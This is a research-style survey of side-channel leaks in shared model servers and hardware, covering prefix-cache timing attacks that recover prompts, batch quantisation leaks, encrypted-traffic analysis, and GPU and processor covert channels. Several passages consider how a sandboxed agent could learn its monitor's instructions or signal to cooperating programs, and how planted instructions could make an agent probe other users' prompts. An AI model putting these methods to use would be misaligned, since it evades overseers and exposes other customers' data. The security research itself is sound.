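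### A definition for shared caches

None of this theory was written for model servers. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) applies noninterference to the prefix cache and examines what a server would have to do to stop any customer from learning whether another had recently sent a given text.

They compare two worlds that differ only in what one account sends, which is either text that other accounts also use or fresh random text of the same length. An observer with a few accounts of its own then sends any requests it likes, within the provider's rate limits. It sees everything that comes back, including the text, when each piece arrives, the usage figures, the error codes and the bills.

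The view has to include requests that have nothing to do with the secret text. When a cache hit saves the server work, the server starts the next request in the queue sooner, so a customer further back can notice the shorter wait. Sun and Xiao measured this effect and found that a single test could reveal a cached text almost every time on one server at moderate load.

Their definition calls a server (β, ε)-secure if, for every pattern of traffic W, every account a and every set of observing accounts that stays within the rate limits β,

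TV(view in W, view in Wᵃ) ≤ ε

Here Wᵃ is the same traffic with account a's shared texts replaced by fresh ones. TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds. It equals the best possible observer's advantage in telling the two worlds apart. At ε = 0 the two worlds look identical, and the server satisfies noninterference.

The definition covers "every pattern of traffic", including an otherwise idle server, so an operator cannot count noise from other customers as protection. This is sensible when an observer can wait for a quiet period.

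### From detecting a text to guessing a secret

Knowing whether one particular text is in the cache may seem a modest achievement. Sun and Xiao show that a limit on this ability also limits how well an observer can guess which of several texts someone sent. Suppose the candidates have equal length and differ in at most d segments, each of which lines up with the cache's blocks. Let μ be the probabilities that the observer assigned to the candidates beforehand, and max μ the largest of them. If the advantage is at most ε for each segment, then the probability of a correct guess is at most

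max μ + (1 − max μ)T, where T = 2dε

The factor of 2d comes from changing one candidate into another in small steps. Each differing segment first becomes random text and then the corresponding segment of the other candidate, and each of these two steps changes the observer's view by at most ε.

Take four equally likely candidates that differ in one segment, on a server with ε = 0.05. Then max μ = 0.25 and T = 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the observer guesses correctly with probability at most

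0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

Blind guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so the cache adds at most 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a correct guess. If the observer had started out 90 percent sure of one candidate, the cache could raise that chance to at most 91 percent.

The bound weakens quickly as the candidates differ in more segments. With ten differing segments, T reaches 1 and the formula permits certainty, so it no longer rules anything out. But if a server meets the full definition, in which all of an account's shared texts change at once, T is 2ε however many segments differ.

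The bound holds only if the server uses the content of prompts solely to look them up in the cache. Sun and Xiao contrast this with servers that filter content or route requests according to it. The bound therefore does not apply to a provider whose safety classifiers read every prompt and sometimes trigger a longer investigation. It covers what the cache reveals, not delays caused by the monitor itself.

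### Why a shared cache cannot be both useful and silent

Operators would like customers to benefit from a shared cache without learning anything about one another. Sun and Xiao prove that this has a strict limit. Consider a customer b, a text x, and k other accounts that also send x or keep it in their requests. If the advantage for any single text is at most ε, replacing x with fresh text in all k accounts changes b's view by at most kε. Let R be the range of whatever b cares about, such as waiting time up to some maximum. Then b's average gain from the other accounts' use of x is at most

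R × k × ε

The proof again proceeds in steps, replacing x in one account at a time with b as the observer. Each replacement can change b's view by at most ε. The result does not depend on how the provider uses customers' identities. It holds because b receives only what is in its view, so any useful benefit is large enough to detect.

In Addagada's measurements, a cached opening cut the wait by about 117 milliseconds. Suppose b counts waiting time up to one second, so R is 1,000 milliseconds. If only one other account uses the text, b can save the full 117 milliseconds only if ε is at least 0.117. If 20 other accounts use it, the theorem requires an ε of only about 0.006.

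The limit is therefore severe for a private document that two customers share, and mild for a popular set of instructions, whose presence in the cache reveals little about any one customer. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the saving, and doesn't show that a server could reach it with so little leakage.

At ε = 0 the gain is zero. The provider can still save computation by skipping the cached work and holding each answer until it would have been ready without the cache. Sun and Xiao prove that a single server using this method could in principle leak nothing. Their proof requires exact release times, a limit that the provider fixes in advance on the length of each processing step, and calculations whose results do not depend on which requests share a batch. The method resembles Lampson's enforcement rule, under which the supervisor slows the program down to match a specification.

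### Where the theorems stop

Sun and Xiao assume that the time a server needs for a processing step depends only on the step's shape, meaning how many tokens and requests it contains and how long their contexts are, apart from noise unrelated to cached content. This is a reasonable approximation for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It fails for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network according to its content, so two steps of the same shape can take different times because their words differ. The theorems exclude these models, such as DeepSeek-V2, but that doesn't mean they are safer. Sun and Xiao's measurements also revealed cached texts on a small mixture-of-experts model.

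The assumption is only approximate, even for dense models. A GPU may run faster after being idle, so a cache hit that briefly idles it can make the following steps faster.

The other restrictions matter more for agents. The theory fits fairly well when the agent is the observer. An agent that sees only the text its harness passes on sees less than the customer in the definition, so a limit on what the customer can learn from the model server also applies to the agent. But the definition doesn't cover what the agent's code can observe inside its sandbox.

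The theory's conditions fit poorly when the observed party is an agent or a monitor. The observer must not use the same account, which rules out an agent and a monitor that share one. The observed account's answers must have fixed lengths, and the timing, length and settings of its later requests must not depend on the content of earlier answers. An agent's requests nearly always depend on that content, because the model's answer determines which command the harness runs next. A monitor's requests also depend on it if the monitor asks for a closer look after reading something suspicious. Sun and Xiao note that without these conditions an account's own behaviour can reveal the secret, even if every account has a separate cache.

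## Experiments on leaks between users of a shared model server

In September 2024, two research groups warned the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, that its prefix cache could reveal one user's prompts to another. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the warnings arrived within a week of each other. Both groups had recovered text on their own servers, though how much they recovered depended heavily on what they knew beforehand.

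### The first recovered prompts

Song and colleagues tried to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Their observer could load those instructions into the cache by using the chatbot, and could also send prompts directly to the same server. They estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process one uncached token. With a single measurement per token, the observer correctly identified 88 percent of cached tokens and mistook 10 percent of uncached tokens for cached ones, an advantage of 0.78. Repeated measurements raised the advantage to about 0.99.

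The observer therefore had little trouble checking a guess, but making the right guess was difficult. It had to recover text from the prefix cache in order, because a token can match only if every token before it matches too. It learned to guess from more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, from which the researchers had set aside 200 as targets. It recovered tokens with 89 percent accuracy, but even from the 100 prompts where it did best, it recovered only 11.58 tokens on average and 81 at most.

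Recoveries tend to be short because the chance of a wrong guess accumulates with each token. An observer who finds each next token with probability 0.95 recovers 10 tokens in a row about 60 percent of the time, and 50 tokens only 8 percent of the time. Raising the probability to 0.99 per token raises the chance of recovering 50 tokens to 61 percent.

The second group's attack on the same software was much more successful. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*I Know What You Asked*, 2025) tested the PromptPeek attack on a model with 13 billion parameters and one Nvidia A100 chip. PromptPeek used the order in which replies came back rather than their exact timing. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to the requests that shared the most text with the cache, so replies to correct guesses came back before replies to wrong ones.

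| What the observer already knew | What it looked for | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template, such as a form with blanks | The user's entries | 99% | 99% |
| The user's entries and the model's answer | The template | 98% | 91% |
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |

The success rates include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely, but only 56 of the 180 that came from a prompt marketplace. Odd symbols and typing errors made those prompts hard to predict. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, recovering the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Short private entries in a known form were the easiest target. In one case, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

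Wu and colleagues gave their observer favourable conditions. It guessed with the same model that the server ran, and the success rates come from tests with only one other user. In a separate test, the recovered texts became shorter once more than 200 users shared the server, because new requests pushed the target text out of memory before the observer had finished. At the simulated rate, 200 users together send less than one request a second, which is very light traffic for a commercial service. The experiments also ran on a single machine, whereas in a cloud with many servers, the observer's guess might never reach the one that holds the text.

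### When response time reveals a cache hit

Song and colleagues estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 saves about 0.045 milliseconds for each cached token, close to the 0.055 milliseconds that Addagada measured. A cached block of 16 tokens therefore saves less than a millisecond. Whether anyone can notice the saving depends on how much response times vary for other reasons.

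Pennas and colleagues studied how text length, model size, chips and load affect the timing gap between cache hits and misses, using models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest model processed text so quickly that caching made almost no difference. With a 7-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's newer H100 chip, hits on short prompts were hard to tell from misses. At high request rates, load hid the gap on all the models and chips.

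Sun and Xiao measured the effect of load. They ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one server and replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud to simulate other customers. At a quarter to a half of the server's capacity, caching a text of 1,024 tokens made the typical response 1 to 16 milliseconds faster, while response times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. An observer who timed only the matching request had an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19, little better than chance. A text of 4,096 tokens was still detectable, with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97.

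On a moderately busy server, the matching request's own response time reveals only the longest texts, but other requests reveal more.

### Why disguising the matching request fails

A cache hit also shortens the wait for each request queued behind it by the full time saved. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier.

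An operator might try to hide a cache hit by delaying the matching answer until it would have been ready without the cache. But the requests behind it have still moved forward, so an observer can learn about the hit from its own other requests, even though they contain none of the text in question. When Sun and Xiao disguised only the matching request, an observer who watched the others still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

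On the server with recorded traffic, at up to half its capacity, this kind of observation detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98, using a single test of each text. The researchers checked this result more carefully than is usual in this field. An early version of the test had an advantage as low as 0.50 on 256-token texts, so they revised it, settled the design before collecting new data, and then repeated the whole experiment without changing any setting. A different traffic recording gave similar results.

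Even an accurate test can mislead when few of the candidate texts are in the cache. A cautious observer in these experiments reported a hit in 732 of 733 cases where the text was cached and in 1 of 782 where it was not. Given the sample size, the true rate of false hits could be as high as 0.61 percent. With that false-hit rate, if one candidate in 1,000 is cached, 1,000 tests would produce one correct hit and about six false ones, so a hit would be right only about 14 percent of the time. If one candidate in 100 is cached, a hit would be right at least 62 percent of the time.

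### Several servers and larger models

The result weakens in larger installations, though not uniformly. The table gives the advantage Sun and Xiao measured with servers running at a quarter and at half of capacity. All rows use the 8-billion-parameter model except the one for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Setting | Length of cached text | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
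| Two servers, requests go where matching text is cached | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests go where matching text is cached | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, requests go where matching text is cached | 4,096 tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Four servers taking turns, one test | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four servers taking turns, one test for each server | 1,024 tokens | 0.41 | 0.34 |
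| One server with an H100 chip | 4,096 tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| One server with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Rotating requests among servers gives good protection against a single test for cached text, because the test usually reaches a server that doesn't hold that text. But ordinary customers' requests miss the cached text just as often, so the operator loses the savings from caching.

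The drop for the larger model has a different cause, which is that at half capacity the observer's own requests overloaded the server and pushed the text out of memory before the test could find it. Something similar happened with the smaller model at three quarters of capacity, where the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time would remove this obstacle. The minimum length also rises on servers that process more tokens in each step. On one newer type of chip, the advantage for 1,024-token texts never exceeded 0.45.

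In a follow-up, *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) returned to the simpler leak, the response time of the matching request itself, on clusters of two, four and eight servers. For long texts, one test had an advantage of only 0.17 to 0.22. They then gave an observer who shared an account with another user eight possible prompts of 7,168 tokens each and asked which one that user had sent. The observer chose correctly in 28 percent of trials, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

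Giving each account its own cache made no measurable difference in that last test because both parties shared an account, as an agent and its monitor might. Sun and Xiao argue that the risk within an account has grown because agents send requests that nobody reviews. They say hidden instructions in something an agent reads could make it use those requests to probe other people's prompts.

The stronger leak, through other customers' requests, may not exist on every service. Sun and Xiao tested three commercial services and could not tell from the timing of short requests whether the service was also processing another prompt of at least 98,000 tokens. If that much work does not visibly affect neighbouring requests, the time saved by a cache hit should not either, at least for the kinds of request they tried.

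### Confirming a guess and finding an unknown text

Sun and Xiao reported an advantage of 0.98 for an observer who already has a text and wants to know whether somebody else sent it recently. They did not try to reconstruct any text. The difference between confirming a known text and reconstructing an unknown one largely determines what an observer can do, though news reports about "stolen prompts" could blur it.

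Confirming that a user submitted a particular document can do harm by itself. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents with a commercial model and sent all its users' requests through one account. An observer with a list of 200 documents could tell which of them another user had submitted, with an average accuracy of 89 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the user is a law firm and the document concerns a company, that may be enough to reveal a planned merger.

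Song and colleagues also tested a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns them to anyone who asks a question with a similar meaning. Their observer tried to detect whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. The observer detected 81.4 percent of such questions with one test and 95.4 percent with five. The false-positive rate averaged about 5 percent, but it was higher in the cases that matter most to someone trying to learn a diagnosis. When a question named the right person and a different illness, the observer was wrong in 11.6 percent of cases with one test and 15.2 percent with five.

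A retrieval system looks up passages and adds them to the user's prompt, so an observer only has to choose from a short list of possible passages. Sun and Xiao set up such a system and tested whether an observer who knew when another user had asked a question could tell which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The observer was right 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent of the time on a server at half capacity, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

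Claims to have recovered unknown text need closer reading. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a 100 percent success rate in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*. They tested vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that can reuse a cached document wherever it appears in a prompt. Ordinary prefix caching gives such documents some protection, because each user's prompt usually begins with private text that an observer can't match. Under prefix caching, a correct guess of the document saved 17.68 milliseconds if the opening also matched, but only 0.06 milliseconds if it did not. LMCache removed that protection, and the response time then also revealed the length of the private text.

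In the recovery test, Sun and colleagues ran 65 tasks of ten tokens each and always included the right token among 21 candidates. Choosing among 21 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take up to 15.6. The experiment shows that the timing signal can identify ten tokens in a row from such lists without a mistake. It does not test how an attacker would come up with the right candidates, and the researchers acknowledge that an unpredictable personal question would need a much longer list.

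To test how predictable private details are, Pennas and colleagues hid the sensitive parts of prompts from four public collections and had a small language model fill them in from context. It succeeded in 22.8 to 52.5 percent of cases, depending on the collection. The test did not involve a cache, so these figures indicate how often an observer might come up with the right candidate. They probably overstate the danger, since the method also counts a politician's name in a news summary as sensitive.

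Each guess an observer makes also enters the cache, so a later hit may come from the observer's own earlier guess rather than another user's prompt. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to model providers, checked for this by repeating its recoveries without the other user's prompt.

A monitor's instructions resemble the system prompts in the first experiment because both are fixed text at the start of every request. An observer would only have to confirm that the monitor used a published prompt, but would have to guess a private one token by token. None of these studies targeted a monitor, and all of them gave the observer direct access to the server and a clock.

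### Requests processed in one batch

Requests in the same batch can also affect one another's results. Servers often round the model's internal numbers to save memory and computation, a technique called quantisation. The software first has to choose how coarsely to round, and some programs make one choice for the whole batch. With 8-bit rounding, the distance between neighbouring values is

(largest value − smallest value) / 255

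If one user's numbers run from −5 to 5, the distance is 10/255, or about 0.039. If another user's request in the same batch contains the value 20, the distance grows to 25/255, or about 0.098, for both users. This slightly changes the first user's results.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, used these changes to recover texts of up to 20 tokens and got 99.6 to 100 percent of the tokens right. Their models had only 1 million to 135 million parameters, and each batch held only two requests. The accuracy figures exclude attempts that took longer than four hours. When they used a model trained on children's stories to help recover news text, 92 of 100 attempts ran out of time.

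In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the observer was much better at confirming a candidate input than at finding an unknown one. When the other user's image was among 10,000 candidates, the observer picked it out in all 20 trials on each of the two deeper networks. After the researchers removed that image from the candidates and asked only which digit it showed, the observer was right in 10 to 16 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

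A simple remedy for this leak is for the server to choose the rounding separately for each token, as many serving programs already do, so that other requests don't affect it. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless found the vulnerable setting in four popular frameworks, and it was the default in one of vLLM's modes. The leak would be harder to use on a commercial service than in the laboratory. The observer needs the exact probability that the model gave to its output, which a harness need not pass on to an agent. Those probabilities also already varied when the researchers sent one prompt to a commercial service 20 times. They also cite work from 2024 in which an observer stole prompts from a batch by exploiting how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to its specialised parts.

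Batching also reveals how busy a server is. According to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), the delays between tokens in a user's own answer have a correlation above 0.9 with how full the server's cache memory is when the server handles four or more requests at once. The correlation comes mainly from large shifts in load, so it is little evidence that the delays track small ones. An agent that could measure these delays might notice that the server had become busier, but it would not know whether the cause was its monitor or another user's long document.

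### Patterns in encrypted traffic

An observer who doesn't use the model server, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, can record the size and timing of encrypted packets as an answer arrives piece by piece. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece. A sandboxed agent could do this only if it could see another party's network traffic.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models from major providers. For 17 of them, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure of how well they found the target conversations without raising false alarms. Scores were lower for Google's models (82 to 84 percent) and Amazon's (71 to 78 percent). Padding the packets, sending several tokens together and adding dummy packets each reduced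 the leak, but none eliminated it.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, with one target conversation among 10,000 others, an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the targets without a single false alarm. They had at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, which is too few to establish this. Even if none of those questions had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.6 in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who finds a fifth of the targets might have only one correct alarm in fourteen. The study does show convincingly that the topic affects the traffic, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare enough for mass surveillance of rare topics.

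*NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover whole conversations, not just their topics, and examines seven common ways of deploying a model. It finds that how much detail an observer can get depends partly on how many tokens the service puts in each packet.

The traffic of a group of agents can also reveal what kind of task they are working on. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models that they ran on their own machines, and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together on a task. From the packets alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7 percent. It identified the agents' type of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and could still recognise tasks from the traffic of only one agent in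 the group. Accuracy would probably be lower on real traffic, with unfamiliar tasks and a mixture of models, because the observer in these tests started with labelled examples of every type and all the agents ran the same small model.

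## Experiments on leaks through shared processors and graphics chips

Most of the observers in those experiments timed a model server's replies. An agent's code often cannot do that, but it always runs on a physical machine, which it may share with other programs.

The processor prevents virtual machines from reading one another's memory, but two on the same host may still share processor caches, main memory, disks and, on some servers, a graphics chip (GPU). When one keeps a component busy, the other waits longer for it, and these delays can leak information. Running the two on separate hosts removes these leaks.

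### Reading a neighbour's memory through the processor

Some processor flaws expose a neighbour's data, not just its activity. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and executes them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in places such as the cache, as Linux Journal's *VMScape* explains. A program can find those traces by timing its own memory accesses.

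Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, were the first widely known attacks of this kind. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre made another program execute the wrong instructions early, which exposed that program's secrets. Horn's talk *Exploiting Branch Target Injection*, from Google's Project Zero, covered leaking a host's memory from inside a virtual machine. Manufacturers and software developers have since added protections, but researchers have kept finding gaps in them.

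*Rain* (2026) combined two flaws, one known since January 2018, that cloud companies considered harmless after earlier fixes. From their own virtual machine, the researchers read the host's memory to find out which other virtual machines were on it. According to SecurityWeek, they then identified the programs running on a victim machine and took its web server's private key. This took 15 hours on average under noisy conditions.

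In its disclosure report, VUSec, the Dutch research group behind the work, said the flaw put customer data at direct risk on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's, where further defences limited the leak to non-sensitive data about the host. The researchers used machines reserved for them, so they put no real customer's data at risk. Google paid them $151,515, and CyberScoop reports that both companies patched the flaw.

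VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, exploits the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which way a program will go. Manufacturers had tried to keep a virtual machine's predictions separate from the host's, but the separation was incomplete on all of AMD's Zen processors and on older Intel processors, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. This let a virtual machine read the memory of the host software that ran it. Kaspersky notes that earlier research on virtual machines had assumed the attacker already had malicious software on the host, which made the threat much less realistic.

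OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports a leak rate of 32 bytes per second and says the researchers obtained a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Leaking a 64-byte key at that rate would take two seconds, so other steps, such as locating the key, must have taken nearly all of the time. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections can prevent the attack and that Linux developers have applied them to the affected software.

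An agent could learn far more from a flaw like this than from a timing signal, including the text of a monitor's instructions if the monitor ran on the same host. But the agent can exploit the flaw only until the operator installs the patch, and if its sandbox lasts for a single session, it may not have the 15 hours needed.

### Data left behind in graphics memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reported that on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, a program could read data that an earlier program had left in a small, fast memory on the chip. The researchers used this to follow another user's conversation with a chatbot, even when the two users' programs ran in separate containers. On one AMD graphics card, each run of a GPU program could leak about 5.5 megabytes.

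Tests did not find the LeftoverLocals flaw on Nvidia devices, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws. Many affected products had no patch when the flaw became public, according to SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals*. A chip that clears its local memory between programs does not have the flaw. Timing leaks are harder to remove because they come from the sharing itself.

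### Dividing one graphics chip

Nvidia gives cloud operators two main ways to divide a GPU among customers. With virtual GPUs, several virtual machines take turns on the whole chip. Multi-Instance GPU splits the chip into up to seven partitions that run at the same time, each with its own computing units, cache and memory.

When virtual machines take turns on a GPU, one can leave traces that the next can observe. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, studied the buffers in which a GPU stores recently used memory addresses. From one virtual machine, they identified web pages viewed in another with up to 91 percent accuracy. They also detected hidden opponents in a video game. The observer needed only an ordinary rented virtual machine on the same GPU. Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent all sell virtual machines that share GPUs. The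 experiments did not involve language models.

Partitions should be safer, and Nvidia's documents describe them as a defence against leaks through the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars* (2026), confirmed that one partition cannot push another's data out of the cache. But they found that starting programs in one partition slows certain memory reads in the others by about 0.7 percent, consistently enough for an unprivileged program to measure. The slowdown comes from memory barriers, commands triggered when a program starts that make the chip finish earlier memory operations before later ones.

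A language model starts thousands of small programs on the GPU for each answer, and their timing pattern differs from model to model. Gu and colleagues recorded these patterns for 20 models and trained a classifier that recognised the models with a score of 94 percent. A similar tool for estimating answer length, tested on one small model, gave the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. This requires a server that handles one prompt at a time. If several prompts share a batch, the observer may learn the lengths of the answers but cannot reliably match them to the prompts.

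The leak affects Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the older A100 and A30, starting a program does not trigger a barrier, so an observer could not recognise models, but two cooperating programs could still signal to each other.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two further leaks between partitions on the GH200, a module that combines a general-purpose processor and a GPU. The module counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory and moves the busiest regions into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share these counters and the driver software that moves the data. An observer who timed the moves could correctly identify, about 94 percent of the time, which of 20 language models was running in another partition.

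A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 partly carried over to another provider's, where it was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated the number of tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, but they tried only one small model and 20 prompts. The observer could even recognise programs that did not use the GPU, because a program that changes its own memory layout delays the driver. It picked the right one of 25 benchmark programs 89 percent of the time.

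In both studies of partitions, the model was always one of the 20 that the classifier knew. A private or modified model would be harder to identify. Nvidia also plans to use partitions for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the cloud operator. It had not released the necessary driver when Gu and colleagues did their tests. Researchers have not yet systematically studied side channels specific to language models in protected hardware, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026).

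### Separate chips in one server

Customers who each have a whole GPU no longer share these components, but they still share the rest of the server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an observer on one GPU and a language model on another. Both GPUs reached the host's main memory through the same memory controller. The observer timed its own reads from main memory, and those reads slowed down when the model's GPU wrote to that memory.

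The delay lasted as long as the model was generating, so it revealed how long each answer was. In six of nine test runs with the three larger models, the observer could tell successive requests apart, and its estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model's own output determined where each answer ended. Requests less than about a second apart merged into one.

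Answer length can also reveal a refusal if the model refuses briefly. The observer distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5 percent accuracy for a very small Qwen model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy was 65 percent in one run and 82 percent in another, and a third run failed. The method did not work on a Mistral model, which answered the forbidden questions at full length.

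This leak occurs only when a model writes to main memory continuously, as some models too large for the GPU do. Song, Cao and colleagues tried hard to find it on a more typical server running vLLM and LMCache. In four configurations, the observer did no better than chance, probably because the server wrote to main memory only in short bursts.

To find the source of the leak, the researchers also measured how much traffic from another GPU delayed the observer's reads. Traffic through the same memory controller added 336 nanoseconds, while traffic through a different controller added only 0.3. Language models caused delays of only a few nanoseconds. The leak clearly depends on more than being in the same server, so an operator who knows how the machine is wired can avoid it by assigning GPUs that use different memory controllers.

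Direct links between GPUs may also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) examines NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. NVLink traffic differs between applications and may depend on the data they process. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that attacks that rely on saturating such a link become harder as links get faster.

### Leak rates and vendor responses

The first two rows below give the rates at which an attacker reads a victim's memory. The other three give the rates at which two cooperating programs send a message, so they don't measure how quickly an observer could learn from a program that shares the hardware but isn't cooperating.

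| Shared component | Study or report | Rate | Remedy or vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, between virtual machines | *Rain* | One web server key in 15 hours on average | Google and Amazon patched it |
| Branch predictor, between host and virtual machine | OODA Loop | 256 bits per second | Fixes available for Linux |
| Partitions of an H100 | Gu and colleagues | Up to 1,570 bits per second | Nvidia says newer chips weaken the signal |
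| Memory counters of a GH200 | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors | Nvidia does not consider it a security issue |
| Memory controller, between separate GPUs | Song, Cao and colleagues | 20 bits per second with few errors | Separate controllers nearly eliminate it |

The slowest of the three covert channels is 200 times as fast as the channel that could send an encryption key in 43 minutes. The channel between H100 partitions still carried at least 770 bits per second when two other busy programs were running on the chip.

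Companies patched the flaws that exposed the contents of memory, but Nvidia has been less concerned about leaks through timing. It told Jin and colleagues that their finding was not a bug, but promised better isolation in newer designs. It gave Gu and colleagues no details of any plan to protect the H100 generation. AMD, whose chips Gu's team could not test, planned to advise customers to follow its usual guidance on side channels.

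Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that their leak was coarse and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared link. Nvidia's first objection is reasonable, since many customers would consider the name of a model and the length of its answers minor secrets. But the covert channels are still a risk for developers who rely on sandboxes to keep agents apart, because a cooperating sender can use them to send any information it has.

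Sharing a GPU also carries risks unrelated to side channels. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts a GPU's memory records and then takes over the whole host.

The observer had no administrator rights on the host in any of the timing experiments, but the researchers arranged for both parties to share hardware. An attacker in a public cloud would first have to get onto the target's machine, which earlier work cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues shows is possible. Two agents that belong to one operator may not need to take this step, because the operator's scheduling software can put them on the same host.

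### Recognising an agent's approval rule

An agent's instructions may tell it to ask the user before any consequential action, or to go ahead without asking. Knowing which rule an agent follows helps an attacker who plants instructions in documents and wants to find agents that will act on them unchecked. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another program on the same GPU could discover an agent's rule.

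The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. One of two rules was already in the agent's cache, and the task that followed was the same under either rule. The rule still affected which of the model's specialised parts, or experts, were used, because the model takes the cached text into account when it processes each new token. The server ran each expert separately, so the processing time depended on which experts the model used. The observer timed only its own work on the chip and never saw the agent's prompts or answers.

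In 120 scenarios where the user had not approved the action, the observer identified the rule with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This corresponds to an advantage of 0.88. Across a wider set of scenarios, it was right 89 percent of the time even when the agent made the same decision under both rules, so that no one could have told the rules apart from those decisions alone.

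Conditions favored the observer, which knew both possible rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had already measured the model under each rule on the same GPU. No other customer was using that part of the chip. The measurements raised the agent's typical processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator could easily notice. When the observer measured less often, the time rose to only 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

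The leak may not exist on servers that combine the experts' work into a fixed sequence. Fu and colleagues found such a sequence in vLLM during decode, but their observer had measured prefill, so the finding does not show whether the leak exists there. Partitioning the chip helped, since an observer in a neighbouring partition detected nothing.

The partition stopped the observer from spying on the agent, but it did not stop two cooperating programs from signalling to each other. In a separate test, a program in one partition sent bits by alternating between heavy work and idling, and a program in another received them by reading the power consumption of the whole board. All 25,920 bits arrived correctly, at one every half second.

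An agent would learn nothing new about its own approval rule this way, because it can already read the rule in its prompt. A monitor's instructions would be more valuable to it, but none of these experiments targeted a monitor. An agent could attempt this only if its sandbox could run programs on the GPU that serves the monitor.

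## What audits of commercial AI services have found

In those experiments, the researchers chose the hardware, the models and the settings. A company that sells access to its models may configure its servers differently, and outsiders can check only by buying access and measuring the responses.

### The Stanford audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and early October 2024. They detected it at eight. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of the eight: Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate.

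The audit compared response times for two kinds of prompts. The first kind shared its first 95 percent with a prompt of 5,000 random letters that another account had already sent. The second kind consisted of random letters that nobody had sent before. If the accounts share a cache, responses to the first kind should be faster; otherwise, the times should be similar. Using random letters made an accidental match with an unrelated customer's prompt practically impossible.

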